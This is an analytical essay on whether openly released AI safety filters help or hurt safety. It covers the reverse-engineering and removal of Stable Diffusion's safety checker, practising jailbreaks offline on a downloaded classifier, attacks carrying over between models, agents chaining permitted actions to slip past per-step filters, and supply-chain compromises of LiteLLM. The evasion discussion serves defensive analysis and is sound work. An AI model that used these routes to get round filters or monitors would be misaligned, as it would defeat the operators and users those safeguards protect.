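Open release brings in outside testers. In December 2025, ROOST, OpenAI and Hugging Face held a hackathon for 75 people around gpt-oss-safeguard, a classifier that applies a policy the operator supplies. *Open Collaboration in Action*, by Chang, Jernite and Shen, lists some of the projects, including two that the charity would want someone to do. One examined whether the model calls controversial statements "good" when given no policy, which would reveal preferences of its own. Another gave it policies or prompts in languages other than English, for use in humanitarian aid.

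But outsiders don't always need the weights to find a fault. François and colleagues cite evidence that Perspective, Google's tool for scoring toxic comments, was stricter with German than with other languages. Perspective runs on Google's servers, and researchers found the problem by sending it text. They needed permission to test it freely and publish the results. Having the weights makes that permission harder to take away and allows tests that a hosted service would not support.

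Faults in open filters are harder to repair than to find. Of the 20 filters in the Convening's comparison, only four list their training data among the released materials, and only two explain their decisions. Someone who notices that a filter blocks innocent questions in Farsi may be unable to trace the cause. She can retrain her own copy, but other users have to learn about the better version and switch to it. Anyone who still installs the original LLM Guard, for example, misses the security fixes in the volunteers' version.

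This conflicts with local control, because if a filter changes only with the developer's consent, she has to keep up with new releases for it to improve. Large companies have staff who do this, but the charity's programmer may install a filter once and not look at it again for two years.

Publication also does not mean that anyone has checked a tool. François and colleagues cite research which found that many tools in the OECD's public catalogue for trustworthy AI measured fairness or explainability with faulty or discredited methods.

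### Whose standards

Perhaps the most distinctive argument for openness is that it allows more than one set of safety standards. François and colleagues argue that people affected by a system know about failures that its developers miss, that companies have conflicts of interest, and that affected people deserve a say regardless. ROOST applies this argument to gpt-oss-safeguard, whose users don't have to adopt OpenAI's rules. For example, one service built on the same technology as the social network Bluesky carries live video and another hosts computer code, so they face different abuses (ROOST, 2026).

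The asylum chatbot has a close real-life counterpart. In 2025, Taraaz, a non-profit that studies technology and human rights, worked with 12 linguists from the volunteer network Respond Crisis Translation, according to the network's *Lost in AI mistranslation*. Their project covered Arabic, Farsi, Pashto and Sorani Kurdish. In *From Evaluation to Guardrails*, Pakzad (2026) reports that native speakers then scored language models' answers to 120 pairs of refugee and asylum scenarios on six criteria based on human rights. The models repeatedly sent people to unsafe places for help, left out necessary warnings and made stereotyped assumptions. The team used these failures to write guardrail policies in English and Farsi, and published the evaluation data on terms agreed with the evaluators.

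Advocates have this kind of adaptation in mind, and a closed filter with a fixed list of harms wouldn't have allowed it. The guardrails did less well. They often approved claims they could not check, such as that an aid organisation existed or that a law was still in force. They also produced made-up terms and gave different scores when the same policy was written in English and in Farsi. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* also reports gaps and inconsistencies between the two languages.

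Pakzad's team next let the guardrail search the web. At a conference in Montreal in June 2026, 35 participants compared versions with and without search, on scenarios they picked themselves. The two versions reached the same verdict 90% of the time. Searching raised the score of one asylum answer by confirming its facts, and lowered another answer from a pass to borderline by finding an error that the version without search had missed. How often the guardrail searched depended heavily on the model doing the judging. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched in every run, about four times on average, while GPT-5 Nano hardly ever did. Both models are closed, so a charity that used either one would still depend on a vendor for the judgement, even with an open policy and open code.

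Other groups have built or tested filters for their own languages. *FanarGuard* (Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar, 2026) presents a filter from Qatar that checks Arabic and English text for cultural fit as well as safety. The dataset built for it contains more than 468,000 prompts and responses, scored by language models. Using models made a dataset this large feasible, but the scores reflect how those models represent Arab culture. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) tests seven safety classifiers in ten African languages, against policies derived from questions that experts wrote.

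All of this took linguists, researchers and money, so most small operators won't do it themselves. Openness has a clear advantage here because it lets them copy someone else's work. A second refugee charity, for example, can start from the published data at little cost.

Good defaults are hard to reconcile with letting each community set its own standards, because a default gives the same rules to everyone who doesn't change it. If a framework came with Llama Guard switched on, the asylum chatbot would get Llama Guard's standard list of harms, which includes nothing about unsafe referrals. If the framework left the policy blank for each community to write, the charity's programmer would probably leave it blank too. A sensible compromise is a general policy that is on by default and easy to replace, but only operators who replace it would get the benefit of local standards.

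### What the Convening's map leaves uncovered

François and colleagues sorted the available tools by hazard and by stage of development: data for training and testing, adjusting the model, filtering, evaluation before release, and monitoring afterwards. They also listed gaps in the available tools. The table gives one tool for each hazard and some of these gaps.

| Hazard | A tool on the map | Main gaps |
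|---|---|---|
| Child abuse | PhotoDNA, which matches known images | New and synthetic images; no open benchmark |
| Harmful content | Llama Guard | Filters mainly for English text chat; few monitoring tools |
| Bias | Winogender, sentence pairs differing in one pronoun | No tools listed for adjusting, filtering or monitoring |
| Private data | Presidio, which finds and masks names and card numbers | No benchmark |
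| Jailbreaks and prompt injection | Prompt Guard | Few datasets beyond English; training methods still experimental |

Thirteen of the 20 filters in their comparison work only in English, and only one accepts images. A default built from this list would protect English-speaking users of a text chatbot much better than it would protect the charity's Farsi speakers.

Tools such as Llama Guard 4 for images and SingGuard-NSFA for agents have since narrowed some gaps. But any filter that checks one step at a time still has difficulty catching problems that arise when an agent combines permitted actions. In the paper's example, a banking agent is allowed to check balances, save payment templates and set up automatic payments. By combining these, it could make three quick transfers of $9,999 at 3 a.m., where a single $30,000 transfer would have set off an alarm. The authors want classifiers that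 judge the whole sequence of actions.

They also doubt that filters can deal with many of the harms they care about most. For example, transcription software that doctors use to record consultations has inserted violent language and imaginary treatments into patients' records. A content filter might catch the violent language, but an invented prescription looks like a real one. The remedy may be to test the product properly before using it, or not to use it.

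The Convening also limited its scope to unintended harm and deliberate misuse by people with little skill, including simple jailbreaks. It set aside motivated, experienced adversaries, as well as data poisoning and hidden backdoors in models. The authors reasonably chose this focus because they thought the debate about openness had concentrated on malicious experts and neglected careless deployment and casual abuse, which account for many of today's problems.

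Even so, the paper's abstract omits this limit when it concludes that openness can improve safety. The paper offers little on determined attackers beyond a comparison with open cybersecurity tools. Its argument therefore applies to a volunteer who asks the asylum chatbot a careless question, or a teenager who pastes in a jailbreak from a forum. It doesn't settle whether open tools would help or hinder a smuggling gang that spends weeks trying to extract asylum seekers' addresses.

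## The case that open tools help people defeat or remove safeguards

A smuggling gang that wants addresses from a charity's asylum chatbot can't delete the chatbot's filter, because it runs on the charity's server. But if the filter is public, the gang can download a copy and practise getting past it. Someone who generates images on his own computer can remove the filter, because it is a file on his disk. Someone who wants to publish a chat model that refuses nothing can use a safety benchmark as a source of requests that models normally refuse.

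These cases involve different people, and evidence about one may have very little bearing on the others, but critics of open safety tools often don't distinguish between them.

| | Who acts | What openness gives them | What they could do without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Removal** | An operator, on their own copy | Readable code, often with an off switch | Run an open-weight model in software that has no filter |
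| **Evasion** | An outsider attacking someone else's system | A private copy of the filter to practise on | Practise on the live system or on other open models |
| **Reuse** | Someone retraining a model | Ready-made harmful requests and ways to score the answers | Collect requests and judge the answers themselves |

### Removal: the filter that came with Stable Diffusion

Stability AI released its image generator to the public on 22 August 2022. Its announcement, *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, described a safety classifier "included by default in the overall software package". The classifier was meant to remove pictures the user might not want, and users could readily adjust its settings. The company was offering users a convenience, so switching it off hardly counts as defeating a safeguard.

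*Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) reports that the developers added the filter only three days before the public release. Researchers who received the model earlier got it without a filter.

The filter examines each finished picture with CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns pictures and captions into lists of numbers, so that a picture and a fitting caption get similar lists. The software contains stored lists for 17 forbidden concepts. It works out how similar the picture is to each one and blacks the picture out if

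sᵢ > tᵢ for at least one concept i

where sᵢ is the similarity to concept i and tᵢ is the threshold for that concept. Three more concepts serve as warning signs. If a picture resembles one of them, the software lowers the 17 thresholds, which makes the filter stricter.

Users could not see what the concepts were, because the software stored them only as numbers. Rando's team worked out 15 of the 17 exactly and found near-perfect matches for the other two. All 17 were sexual, and the three warning signs were depictions of children. The filter was therefore stricter about sexual content when a child appeared in the picture, but it had no concept for violence, including violence against children.

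It also blocked some harmless pictures for no obvious reason. When the team asked for Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the filter blocked 8 of 15 attempts, none of them explicit. It blocked none when they replaced him with Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz or an unnamed man or woman. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski (2023) decided against using the filter to judge pictures because of its high false positive rate. But the filter flagged only 40% of the images that people had marked as unsafe in *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024), a public effort to find failures in image generators, partly because it looks mainly for sexual content.

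The developers told Rando's team that they had hidden the filter's concepts to spare users explicit material. A page belonging to LAION, which assembled the training data, had a plain list of them, but nothing there connected the list to Stable Diffusion. The filter's official model card, Ozoani's *stable diffusion safety checker*, has "More information needed" in place of a contact.

Hiding the filter's list gave little protection. Rando and colleagues could get sexual pictures past the filter without knowing what was on the list, and nobody needs the list to delete the filter. The secrecy mostly hurt developers who were building products on the model and couldn't tell that they needed something else to catch violence. The researchers concluded that safety measures should be more open, with full documentation, a public record of known failures and a contact for reporting new ones. The filter's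 code was public, though, which made their study possible. According to *DiffGuard* (2024), researchers focused on this filter because it was the only open one made for this kind of image generator.

The programs that people used to run Stable Diffusion treated the filter in different ways. AUTOMATIC1111's web interface, one of the most popular, included it but left it off by default. In December 2022 the developer removed it in a small code change, AUTOMATIC's *remove NSFW filter and its dependency*, which deleted a 42-line file, one setting and one software requirement. Anyone who still wanted the filter could "find it in the extensions section" and download it separately.

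The developer created a replacement extension the same day, listed on Ecosyste.ms as *stable-diffusion-webui-nsfw-censor*. By late October 2024 it had 116 stars, which are a kind of public bookmark and don't count installations. Most users probably noticed no difference when the filter disappeared, since it had already been off.

InvokeAI, another popular program, kept the filter and let users decide whether to use it. An older InvokeAI manual describes an installer option to turn the filter on by default. A later one, InvokeAI's *Invisible Watermark and the NSFW Checker*, describes a switch in the settings menu and says the team avoids the name "safety checker" because the filter frequently misses violence and gore. The manual also gives a practical reason to leave the filter off: it needs 1.2 gigabytes of graphics memory on top of the 3.4 that the model uses, so it won't run on cards with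 less than 6 gigabytes. Someone with an old computer might remove it for that reason alone.

Developers can also add filters. In May 2024 rickstaa, in *feat(text-to-image): integrate NSFW safety checker*, added the same filter to another image-generation program, where it notifies users of sexual images, and turned it on by default. Hosting companies have more control, because their customers don't have the files. Replicate's *Safety checking* says the company turns on a safety checker for pictures made on its website with two popular models and their variants, even though the checker is sometimes too restrictive. On Stability AI's own hosted service, customers who want the safeguards off have to apply through its *request to disable default safeguards*, which asks for a description of how they moderate content, evidence that the moderation works, and a signed acceptance of responsibility.

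Anyone who holds the model's weights can run them without the filter, so even a filter whose code nobody could read would have been easy to avoid. The critics are right that a visible off switch makes removal easier, and some people who would use one wouldn't look for other software. But one programmer can publish an unfiltered version that everyone else can download.

In 2024, two officials at CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, distinguished harms that a model's deployer wants from harms that the deployer is trying to prevent. In *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don't Forget the Lessons of Open Source Software*, Cable and Black use "deployer" to mean the operator. They expect malicious deployers to "inevitably" get round many protections, and they look for remedies elsewhere, such as filtering training data and supporting victims. Protection is more promising where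 the deployer wants it. The asylum charity wants its filter to work, so its ability to delete the filter endangers no one.

An output filter can do little against people who run a model themselves to produce harmful images, because they would turn it off. The worst misuse of Stable Diffusion, creating child sexual abuse material, is an example. *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024) examines version 1.5 of the model, released in October 2022. Thorn, a non-profit that builds technology to protect children from abuse, found that offenders most often used versions of this model that other people had trained further on adult sexual images. Some offenders also trained models on existing abuse material.

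Thorn therefore concentrates on what happens before anyone uses the model. It wants developers to remove abuse images from training data and to avoid training one model on both adult sexual content and ordinary pictures of children. Rando's team likewise thought choosing training data carefully would probably prevent far more misuse than any output filter.

Stability AI partly did this with version 2, which it trained without nude images. The Decoder's *stable diffusion v2 removes nude images and causes protests* reports that when users protested, Emad Mostaque, then head of the company, replied in part that people could train such content back in. That takes more work than deleting a 42-line file, but only one person has to do it and share the result. Thorn doubts that more care by the original developers would have achieved much unless the hobbyists who adapted the model had also been careful.

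### Evasion: practising on a public classifier

OpenAI released its gpt-oss-safeguard classifiers in late October 2025. The following week, *OpenAI's new safety tools are designed to make AI models harder to jailbreak* (Nolan, 2025) reported objections from several experts. The most direct came from David Krueger, a professor at the AI institute Mila who works on AI safety. He said that releasing the models openly "can help attackers as well as defenders", because access to them makes it easier to find ways past these classifiers and similar safeguards.

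With a private copy, the gang can practise without leaving a trace in the charity's logs. Nolan notes that software can test hundreds of thousands of candidate messages. The gang can also see the score behind each verdict, and so tell whether a change in wording has brought a message closer to getting through. It then needs to send the real chatbot only the messages that worked on the copy.

After getting a message past the copy, the gang still faces several obstacles to getting the addresses. gpt-oss-safeguard classifies messages using a policy that the charity wrote, and the gang probably hasn't seen it. A message that passes under a guessed policy could fail under the real one, though an operator who copies a published policy word for word loses this advantage. The message must also get the chatbot's own model to do what the gang wants, and the reply may have to pass a second check. Even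 then, the gang gets nothing if the chatbot can open only the logged-in user's file.

Krueger mentioned "similar safeguards", so his worry extends to systems that don't use OpenAI's classifiers. Researchers have found that some attacks generated automatically on open models also work on closed ones. They suspect that language models represent text in similar ways. Nolan concludes that publishing the classifiers might make every AI model less secure.

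The same finding also weakens the objection. If attacks carry over from one model to another, attackers could already practise on the many open models available before OpenAI released these two. Another open classifier helps attackers most when their target uses that classifier or a closely related one, and much less otherwise. Krueger's remarks don't include an estimate of the size of this effect. Measuring it would require experiments that compare attackers with and without a copy of the classifier.

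Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, accepts that publication gives attackers a chance to learn. But he argues that determined attackers will probably succeed anyway, so developers may as well have tools that work against "the less-determined folks". He told Nolan that his group had recently discovered by accident a method that got past all the major developers' safeguards about 95% of the time.

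If that figure is right, keeping a filter secret provided very little protection in late 2025. But Trager gave it in an interview, without saying which requests his group tried or how they counted a success. His argument also depends on closed safeguards staying weak. If a company built a closed filter that stopped most skilled attackers, publishing it would do real harm, and the claim that attackers will succeed anyway would no longer be a good reason to publish.

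Another problem with dividing attackers into the determined and the rest is that the first group can share its methods with the second. A skilled person may spend a month finding a way past a public filter and then post it on a forum, where people with little skill can quickly copy it. Openness would then have made casual misuse easier as well. How often this happens depends on how quickly operators learn about the method and change their systems, and a small charity is likely to be slow.

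Vasilios Mavroudis, principal research scientist at the Alan Turing Institute in Britain, expects "some kind of short-term pain" from sharing how defences work, followed by defences that are hard to get around. Outsiders would find the weak points, and some might retrain the models to resist attacks better. He also thinks the classifiers will help small businesses that couldn't train their own.

This is persuasive for organisations that keep their defences up to date. Mavroudis says that OpenAI probably sees little risk to its main models, since it has other safeguards and employs people who constantly test them. The charity has neither, and it may still be running the first version of the filter when the better one comes out. In the short term, the release would then mostly harm small operators, the people it is supposed to help. They may still be better off, because many of them would otherwise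 have no filter.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, warns that if the whole industry adopts standards developed by OpenAI, this could entrench one company's view of safety and cut short efforts to find out what other sectors need. gpt-oss-safeguard partly addresses this concern by letting each operator write the rules. But OpenAI's training still influences how the model interprets those rules, and a hospital and a games company might want "dangerous" interpreted quite differently. Nolan's article also raises the possibility that such tools give businesses a false sense of security.

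### What the comparison with cybersecurity can support

Security researchers have argued for decades about publishing tools that both defenders and attackers can use. Cable and Black, who led CISA's work on open source software, say the debate has led to a general consensus that open tools help defenders more than they help attackers, and that attackers often get hold of the tools anyway. They think AI can benefit in the same way, though they admit they can't foresee every use of it. François and colleagues quote this passage and apply its argument to open tools for AI safety.

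The consensus deserves some weight because it comes from people who deal with attacks for a living, but Cable and Black report it without measuring it. The figures in their post are economic, with an estimated $4.15 billion to produce the world's open source software and $8.8 trillion in value created. They don't show whether publishing a particular security tool prevented more break-ins than it caused.

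Their argument also assumes that AI is similar enough to other software for the same lesson to apply. Two of their colleagues, Lai and Spring, explicitly call AI "a type of software system" in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*. That is true of the program that runs a classifier, which can have ordinary bugs that programmers fix in the usual way, but the same does not hold for the classifier's judgments.

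If a login page lets people in when they type an unusually long password, a programmer can find and correct the faulty line, and the trick stops working wherever the operator installs the update. A classifier that approves a harmful message usually has no faulty line to correct, because its decision comes from millions or billions of numbers set in training. Developers instead train it on more examples, which makes similar mistakes rarer but doesn't rule them out.

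If a filter catches 99.9% of the wordings an attacker might try, an attacker who tests 10,000 of them on his own copy can expect about ten to get through. Retraining might raise the catch rate to 99.99%. The filter would then let through a tenth as many, but the attacker would still expect to find one, and he may need only one. This calculation treats attempts as independent, which real attempts are not, and a clever search would do better than chance.

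Rando's team appeals to an old rule of cryptography, that a system should stay secure even if everyone knows how it works. The rule is sound, but a cipher that follows it still relies on a secret key, which the owner can change if it leaks, and a downloaded classifier has no exact equivalent. The closest things are the operator's private policy, the threshold and any extra checks, and an attacker may be able to work some of these out by sending messages and seeing which get through.

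Open AI models are also harder to inspect than ordinary code. In its 2026 guidance on open source software, quoted by CyberScoop, CISA says that government agencies can "directly assess code quality and security" instead of trusting the vendor, but it makes an exception for AI. According to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software* (2026), developers can release a model under an open licence while withholding the training data, so users may be unable to tell where the model came from or whether anyone has tampered with it. In such cases, CISA advises treating the model as proprietary software of uncertain origin and applying stricter controls. This advice covers most open filters, since few of those in the Columbia comparison came with their training data.

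Once people have downloaded an open tool, nobody can recall their copies. The same is true of ordinary software, and many companies run old versions with known security holes. With a safety classifier, the danger comes mainly from operators who keep using the old version, because an attacker's copy of it is much less useful once an operator has installed a better filter.

Withdrawing a generative model is harder, because the people misusing it have no reason to update. Stable Diffusion 1.5 disappeared from Hugging Face in 2024, after David Evan Harris contacted some of the organisations behind it while writing about its misuse. Thorn thinks Runway, which had released the model, probably took it down. Other sites, including GitHub and Civitai, did not appear to have taken similar action, and people were still using versions made by hobbyists.

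### Reuse: safety data in the hands of someone who wants no refusals

Developers test whether a model refuses harmful requests by sending it harmful requests, and many publish theirs so that others can repeat the test. Schramowski released I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts for image generators, with scores from three detectors for how inappropriate the resulting pictures were. It accompanied an open method for suppressing such pictures without a separate filter. *Adversarial Nibbler* classifies failures by type, and one of its breakdowns includes 805 sexual and 259 violent examples.

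Someone who wants a model that never refuses could also use open safety tools and research. They could check for remaining refusals with requests that a safe model should turn down, and count the harmful answers with a safety classifier. A published account of how a safety method works might help them reverse it. These uses are plausible, but the argument still needs evidence that people who remove refusals depend on safety data.

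The case of Stable Diffusion 1.5 suggests that some offenders have little need for a public benchmark. Those whom Thorn describes relied on models trained on adult sexual images, and some added abuse material of their own. The I2P benchmark came from prompts by real users that were already in circulation. The researchers added the selection and the scores, which might save someone trying to misuse a model some time. That person would still need a model whose weights they could change, because a benchmark can measure a closed model's refusals but can't remove them.

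If developers kept all test data secret, outsiders could no longer check a company's claims about its own filter. Developers can instead hold back part of it, as Mozilla does with the probes it reserves for its paid scanner. How much to withhold should depend on the subject. A list of insults teaches nobody anything harmful, but detailed questions about growing a dangerous virus may contain useful hints even without the answers. A developer could publish the scores for those questions and show the questions themselves only to testers it has vetted.

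## The case that shared tools give false assurance and fail together

An open-source filter can make a system less safe, even if attackers learn nothing from it, by giving the operator too much confidence. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot can open only the logged-in customer's record. The pharmacy adds a well-known filter, and the manager now feels safe enough to let the chatbot search every record so that it can help people who are collecting medicine for a relative. The filter stops most attempts to get other customers' prescriptions, but before the change the chatbot couldn't reveal them at all.

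Critics who take this third position can accept that a tool does roughly what its makers claim, but they doubt that it makes deployed systems safer. They argue that people may rely on the tool for things it doesn't do, and that a fault in a popular tool affects every system that uses it.

### When a filter makes people less careful

How careless would an operator have to become to cancel a filter's benefit? Call the harm that the system would cause without the filter H, and the detection rate d. The harm that remains with the filter is

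H × (1 − d)

If the filter catches 70% of harmful requests, H has to more than triple (1 / 0.3 ≈ 3.3) to cancel the filter's benefit. If it catches 20%, H has to grow by only a quarter. False assurance is therefore most dangerous when a weak filter has a good reputation. The pharmacy's case is worse still, because the harm from leaked prescriptions was zero until the manager widened the chatbot's access, and only a perfect filter could bring it back to zero.

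It is less clear how often operators behave like this. Nolan reports that some experts warn OpenAI's open classifiers may give companies a false sense of security, since a company may trust its filter while attackers study a copy. This is a prediction, and her article has no data on what companies did after installing one. Researchers could test it directly by giving some developers a chatbot with a filter and others the same chatbot without one, then comparing how long each group tests it and what they let it open.

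Road-safety researchers have argued for decades over a similar idea, risk compensation, which holds that drivers who wear seat belts take more risks. Even a settled answer would be hard to apply to chatbots, because a driver who speeds may get hurt, while the customer bears most of the harm if a pharmacy's chatbot leaks a prescription.

Operators also have a reason to want to look safe. François and colleagues say that reputational risk is often a key motive for adding safeguards where regulation is missing or unsettled. A company with that motive gets part of the benefit to its reputation as soon as it can say it has a filter, even if nobody has tested it. Suppliers can benefit from looking safe too. Nolan attributes some of Anthropic's popularity with businesses to a perception that its models have stronger guardrails, and reports suspicions that OpenAI released its classifiers partly to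 reduce that advantage.

### Measuring what is easy to measure

Suppose the pharmacy's filter reports that it blocked 400 messages last month. The manager may take this as a sign that it works, but the number would also go up if the filter started blocking messages from worried parents. The report doesn't include the harmful messages that got through. The software counts blocked messages automatically, but someone has to spend hours reading a sample of the allowed messages to estimate how many harmful ones it missed.

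An older group of tools provides a precedent. *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a report for the non-profit World Privacy Forum, examined what it calls AI governance tools, meaning questionnaires, frameworks and software for measuring or reducing the risks of AI systems. It drew on expert interviews and an in-depth review of 18 tools, concentrating on those published by governments and international bodies. Seven of the 18 (39%) mentioned, recommended or used at least one of three measures that had been criticised in the academic literature on fairness and explainability tools from 2017 to 2023.

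One of the three is the "four-fifths rule", which US officials introduced in 1978 to detect discrimination in hiring. It compares how often an employer selects people from different groups. If a company hires 50% of the men who apply and 38% of the women, the ratio is 0.76, which is below 0.8, so the rule flags possible discrimination. Andrews notes in *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools* that US employment officials have warned against judging a hiring process by this ratio alone. Some AI tools nevertheless apply it outside hiring and in other countries. Kaye told Andrews that the rule is spreading as "an easy automated way" to measure unequal effects. Software can calculate the ratio from two percentages, but it takes an investigation to find out whether a hiring test asks about the right skills.

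The other two, SHAP and LIME, estimate how much each input contributed to a model's output. They typically explain a single decision, such as why a bank's model rejected one loan application. Kaye and Dixon object to using them to explain a complex model as a whole, which can produce misleading results.

The 39% figure needs care because a tool counted even if it was only mentioned. Singapore's AI Verify included SHAP in its software, so its users would have received SHAP's explanations. The US Government Accountability Office only named a fairness toolkit as an example of guidance that agencies might consider. The Monetary Authority of Singapore is also among the seven, although it cautioned in one document that explanation methods such as SHAP and LIME "may themselves introduce bias".

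The catalogue of tools published by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counts as one of the seven. Kaye and Dixon list 15 of its entries in their appendix as using or mentioning the criticised measures, but report "at least 12" in their main findings. Even 15 is not obviously "many", since they describe the catalogue as among the largest of its kind.

The catalogue does show how a list can suggest more checking than its publisher has done. Its own description, which Kaye and Dixon quote, said that OECD staff vetted submissions "to ensure accuracy and objectivity". Karine Perset, who leads the OECD's work on AI governance, told Andrews that she agreed with the report's concerns, but that the OECD can't vet every tool and doesn't endorse any of them. Both statements could be true if the staff checked that the descriptions were accurate without testing the methods. A busy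 developer could easily miss the difference. (Dixon knew the catalogue from the inside, having helped to create it.)

The review covered fairness and explanations, not chatbot filters, and it didn't measure whether anyone became overconfident. Its best evidence is that official publishers shared methods that specialists had already criticised in print. Kaye and Dixon want documentation, testing, and protection against conflicts of interest, but they don't conclude that the publishers should withdraw their tools. The equivalent for a safety classifier, which might have made the pharmacy's manager reconsider, would be a label listing the languages and attacks its makers tested, when it was last trained, and the uses it isn't fit for.

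### One company's idea of safety

Even a well-labelled filter contains somebody's judgement of what is harmful. John Thickstun makes this point in objecting to the industry adopting OpenAI's standards. He told VentureBeat, in a remark Nolan quotes, that safety "is not a well-defined concept", and that any version of it therefore reflects the priorities of the organisation that built it and the "limits and deficiencies" of its models.

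Operators can write their own policies for gpt-oss-safeguard, which answers the part of the objection about priorities, at least for those with the skill to do it. In March 2026 OpenAI said that even experienced teams often struggle to turn safety goals into precise rules, and offered its ready-made teen policies as a remedy. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, which advised on the policies, said many developers had been starting from scratch and that the policies would help "set a meaningful safety floor across the ecosystem".

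If Torney is right, many products will soon apply much the same policy text from OpenAI. That is an improvement for a developer who had no policy, but anything OpenAI and its advisers left out will be missing from all those products unless somebody adds it.

One of the advisers, everyone.ai, did write a separate policy on risks such as exclusivity and overreliance, which aren't headings in OpenAI's six policies. A chatbot that tells a lonely 14-year-old it is her only real friend might not produce anything violent, sexual or dangerous enough for a content policy to catch. The group could add the missing rules without asking OpenAI to change its own, which supports the reply to Thickstun. But everyone.ai has a chief scientist, and organisations without that expertise might not be able to do the same.

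The other part of his objection, about the limits of the model, is harder to answer, because the same trained model interprets every operator's policy. If it misreads slang or sarcasm, it may do so under any policy. In OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, the larger model judged every policy correctly for fewer than half of the test items. Rewriting a policy can correct some of these mistakes, but it may not remove a weakness that comes from training.

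### A gap that many systems share

In a hypothetical group of 100 chatbots, each chatbot's filter misses one in ten harmful wordings. If all the chatbots use the same filter, a given wording gets through on all of them or none. If each has its own filter, and the filters' mistakes are unrelated, the wording gets through on about ten. The average number of failures per wording is the same in both cases.

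The difference appears when an attacker can choose the wording. Against the shared filter, he needs about ten tries to find wording that works, and can then send it to the other 99 chatbots, for a total of about 110 messages. Against 100 different filters, he has to search again for each one, which takes about 1,000 messages. Sharing therefore cuts the number of messages he needs by a factor of about nine, even though the shared filter is no less accurate than the others.

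A second filter adds less protection as a backup if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Two filters that each miss 10% of harmful messages would together miss only 1% if their mistakes were unrelated. If the second is a retrained copy of the first, together they could still miss close to 10%. An operator who doesn't know where the filters came from may badly overestimate the protection.

Real filters fall somewhere between these extremes. As Nolan notes, attacks developed on one model sometimes work on another, so 100 filters from 100 companies would still share some weaknesses. The harm from sharing a filter also depends on what operators would do otherwise. Sharing adds a new risk for an operator who would have built a different filter of equal quality. But if the operator would have had no filter, the attacker's first message would have got through anyway.

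A shared filter is also easier to repair. Once its developers fix a weakness, all 100 operators can install the fix, whereas 100 teams with their own filters would each have to discover the problem. This helps only if someone still maintains the shared filter and the operators trust its updates.

### The tool as a dependency

A filter or guardrail library is also ordinary software that runs on the operator's computers. It can have bugs, its maintainers can lose interest or sell the business, and someone can slip malicious code into a new version.

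The evidence on bugs comes from AI software in general. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) collected 295 security advisories, which are public notices of vulnerabilities, from the code-sharing site GitHub. All were published between January 2025 and January 2026 and mentioned language models or related software. Most of the flaws were familiar kinds, such as letting an outsider run commands on the server. About one in five had no fix when the researchers collected the data, including 30 of 162 in Python packages, the most common group, and 10 of 22 in packages in the language Go.

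Shifat and colleagues also read a random sample of 100 advisories closely and sorted them by a standard list of AI risks. An advisory could belong to several categories. The largest was supply-chain risk, with 44 advisories, followed by excessive agency with 20 and prompt injection with 18. Supply-chain risk here means a weakness that enters through a component, such as a plug-in or a library, so the figure doesn't mean that 44 of the 100 packages contained malicious code.

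Users may be exposed to such flaws for a long time. In *Security in the Wild*, Gomez-Rangel, Lee and Liu studied 50 vulnerabilities in popular AI applications and the programs that run models on a user's own hardware. The median time from the release of a vulnerable version to the release of a corrected one was 41 days for the applications and about 400 days for the programs that run models. Four flaws had no fix. These periods include the time before anyone noticed the flaw, so they don't show how quickly maintainers respond to a report. Some are also overestimates, because the researchers counted from the project's first release when an advisory didn't say when a flaw first appeared.

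Attackers can also use a security tool to break into a system. This happened in March 2026 to LiteLLM, an open gateway that gives programs access to more than 100 language models through one interface. Like a guardrail library, LiteLLM often sits between an application and its model, though it isn't a safety classifier. It may also run alongside passwords and keys for other services.

*人気のAIモデル管理ライブラリLiteLLMにサプライチェーン攻撃* (三木, 2026) reports that a group called TeamPCP compromised Trivy, an open scanner for security problems in software, on 19 March. LiteLLM's build system automatically installed the compromised version, and the attackers obtained the credentials to publish under LiteLLM's name. On 24 March they uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* says these versions searched a computer for passwords and cloud keys and sent them to a web address that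 resembled the company's.

Accounts differ on how long the two versions stayed available. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) gives 40 minutes. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* gives about three hours and lists the times of the first upload and the quarantine. Snyk puts LiteLLM's downloads at 3.4 million a day, which would mean roughly 94,000 downloads in 40 minutes or 425,000 in three hours. Those are upper limits on downloads of the two versions, since many programs are set to install a specific older one. The security firm CloudSEK estimated that the attack exposed some 2,500 organisations, but SC Media adds that this figure is a reconstruction and needs independent checking.

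Some users were unaffected because of how they had installed the software. *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, a notice from the Turkish university METU, relays LiteLLM's assurance that its official Docker image was safe. The image, a packaged copy of the program with everything it needs to run, specified exact versions of its components.

Seven months later, on 21 October, that route failed too. Attackers used LiteLLM's own release system to publish another malicious version, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). For about two and a half hours, anyone who fetched the image labelled "latest" or "main-stable" got the malware. In the Python package, the malicious code ran whenever Python started, even in programs that never used LiteLLM.

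The attackers had taken over the GitHub accounts of three engineers. They changed the release process from one account, approved the release from another, and deleted records from the third, so requiring a second person's approval did not stop them. They had found the engineers' access tokens in the logs of an internal copy of LiteLLM that was reachable from the internet. The coding assistant Claude Code sometimes included such tokens in its responses, which LiteLLM could record. Logs are a standard safeguard for spotting abuse, but these gave the attackers access to the release system. The LiteLLM team at first suspected a recently patched vulnerability, but two days later *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traced the break-in to a master key that had been in a public repository since May.

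Both attacks show that each added tool brings another group of maintainers whose accounts an operator has to trust. The charity's only programmer might add a filter, a library to connect it and a scanner to test it, but she can't check the security of the people behind any of them. Neither attack involved a safety classifier, though, and they don't show that security scanners do more harm than good, because nobody has counted the problems that Trivy caught in other months.

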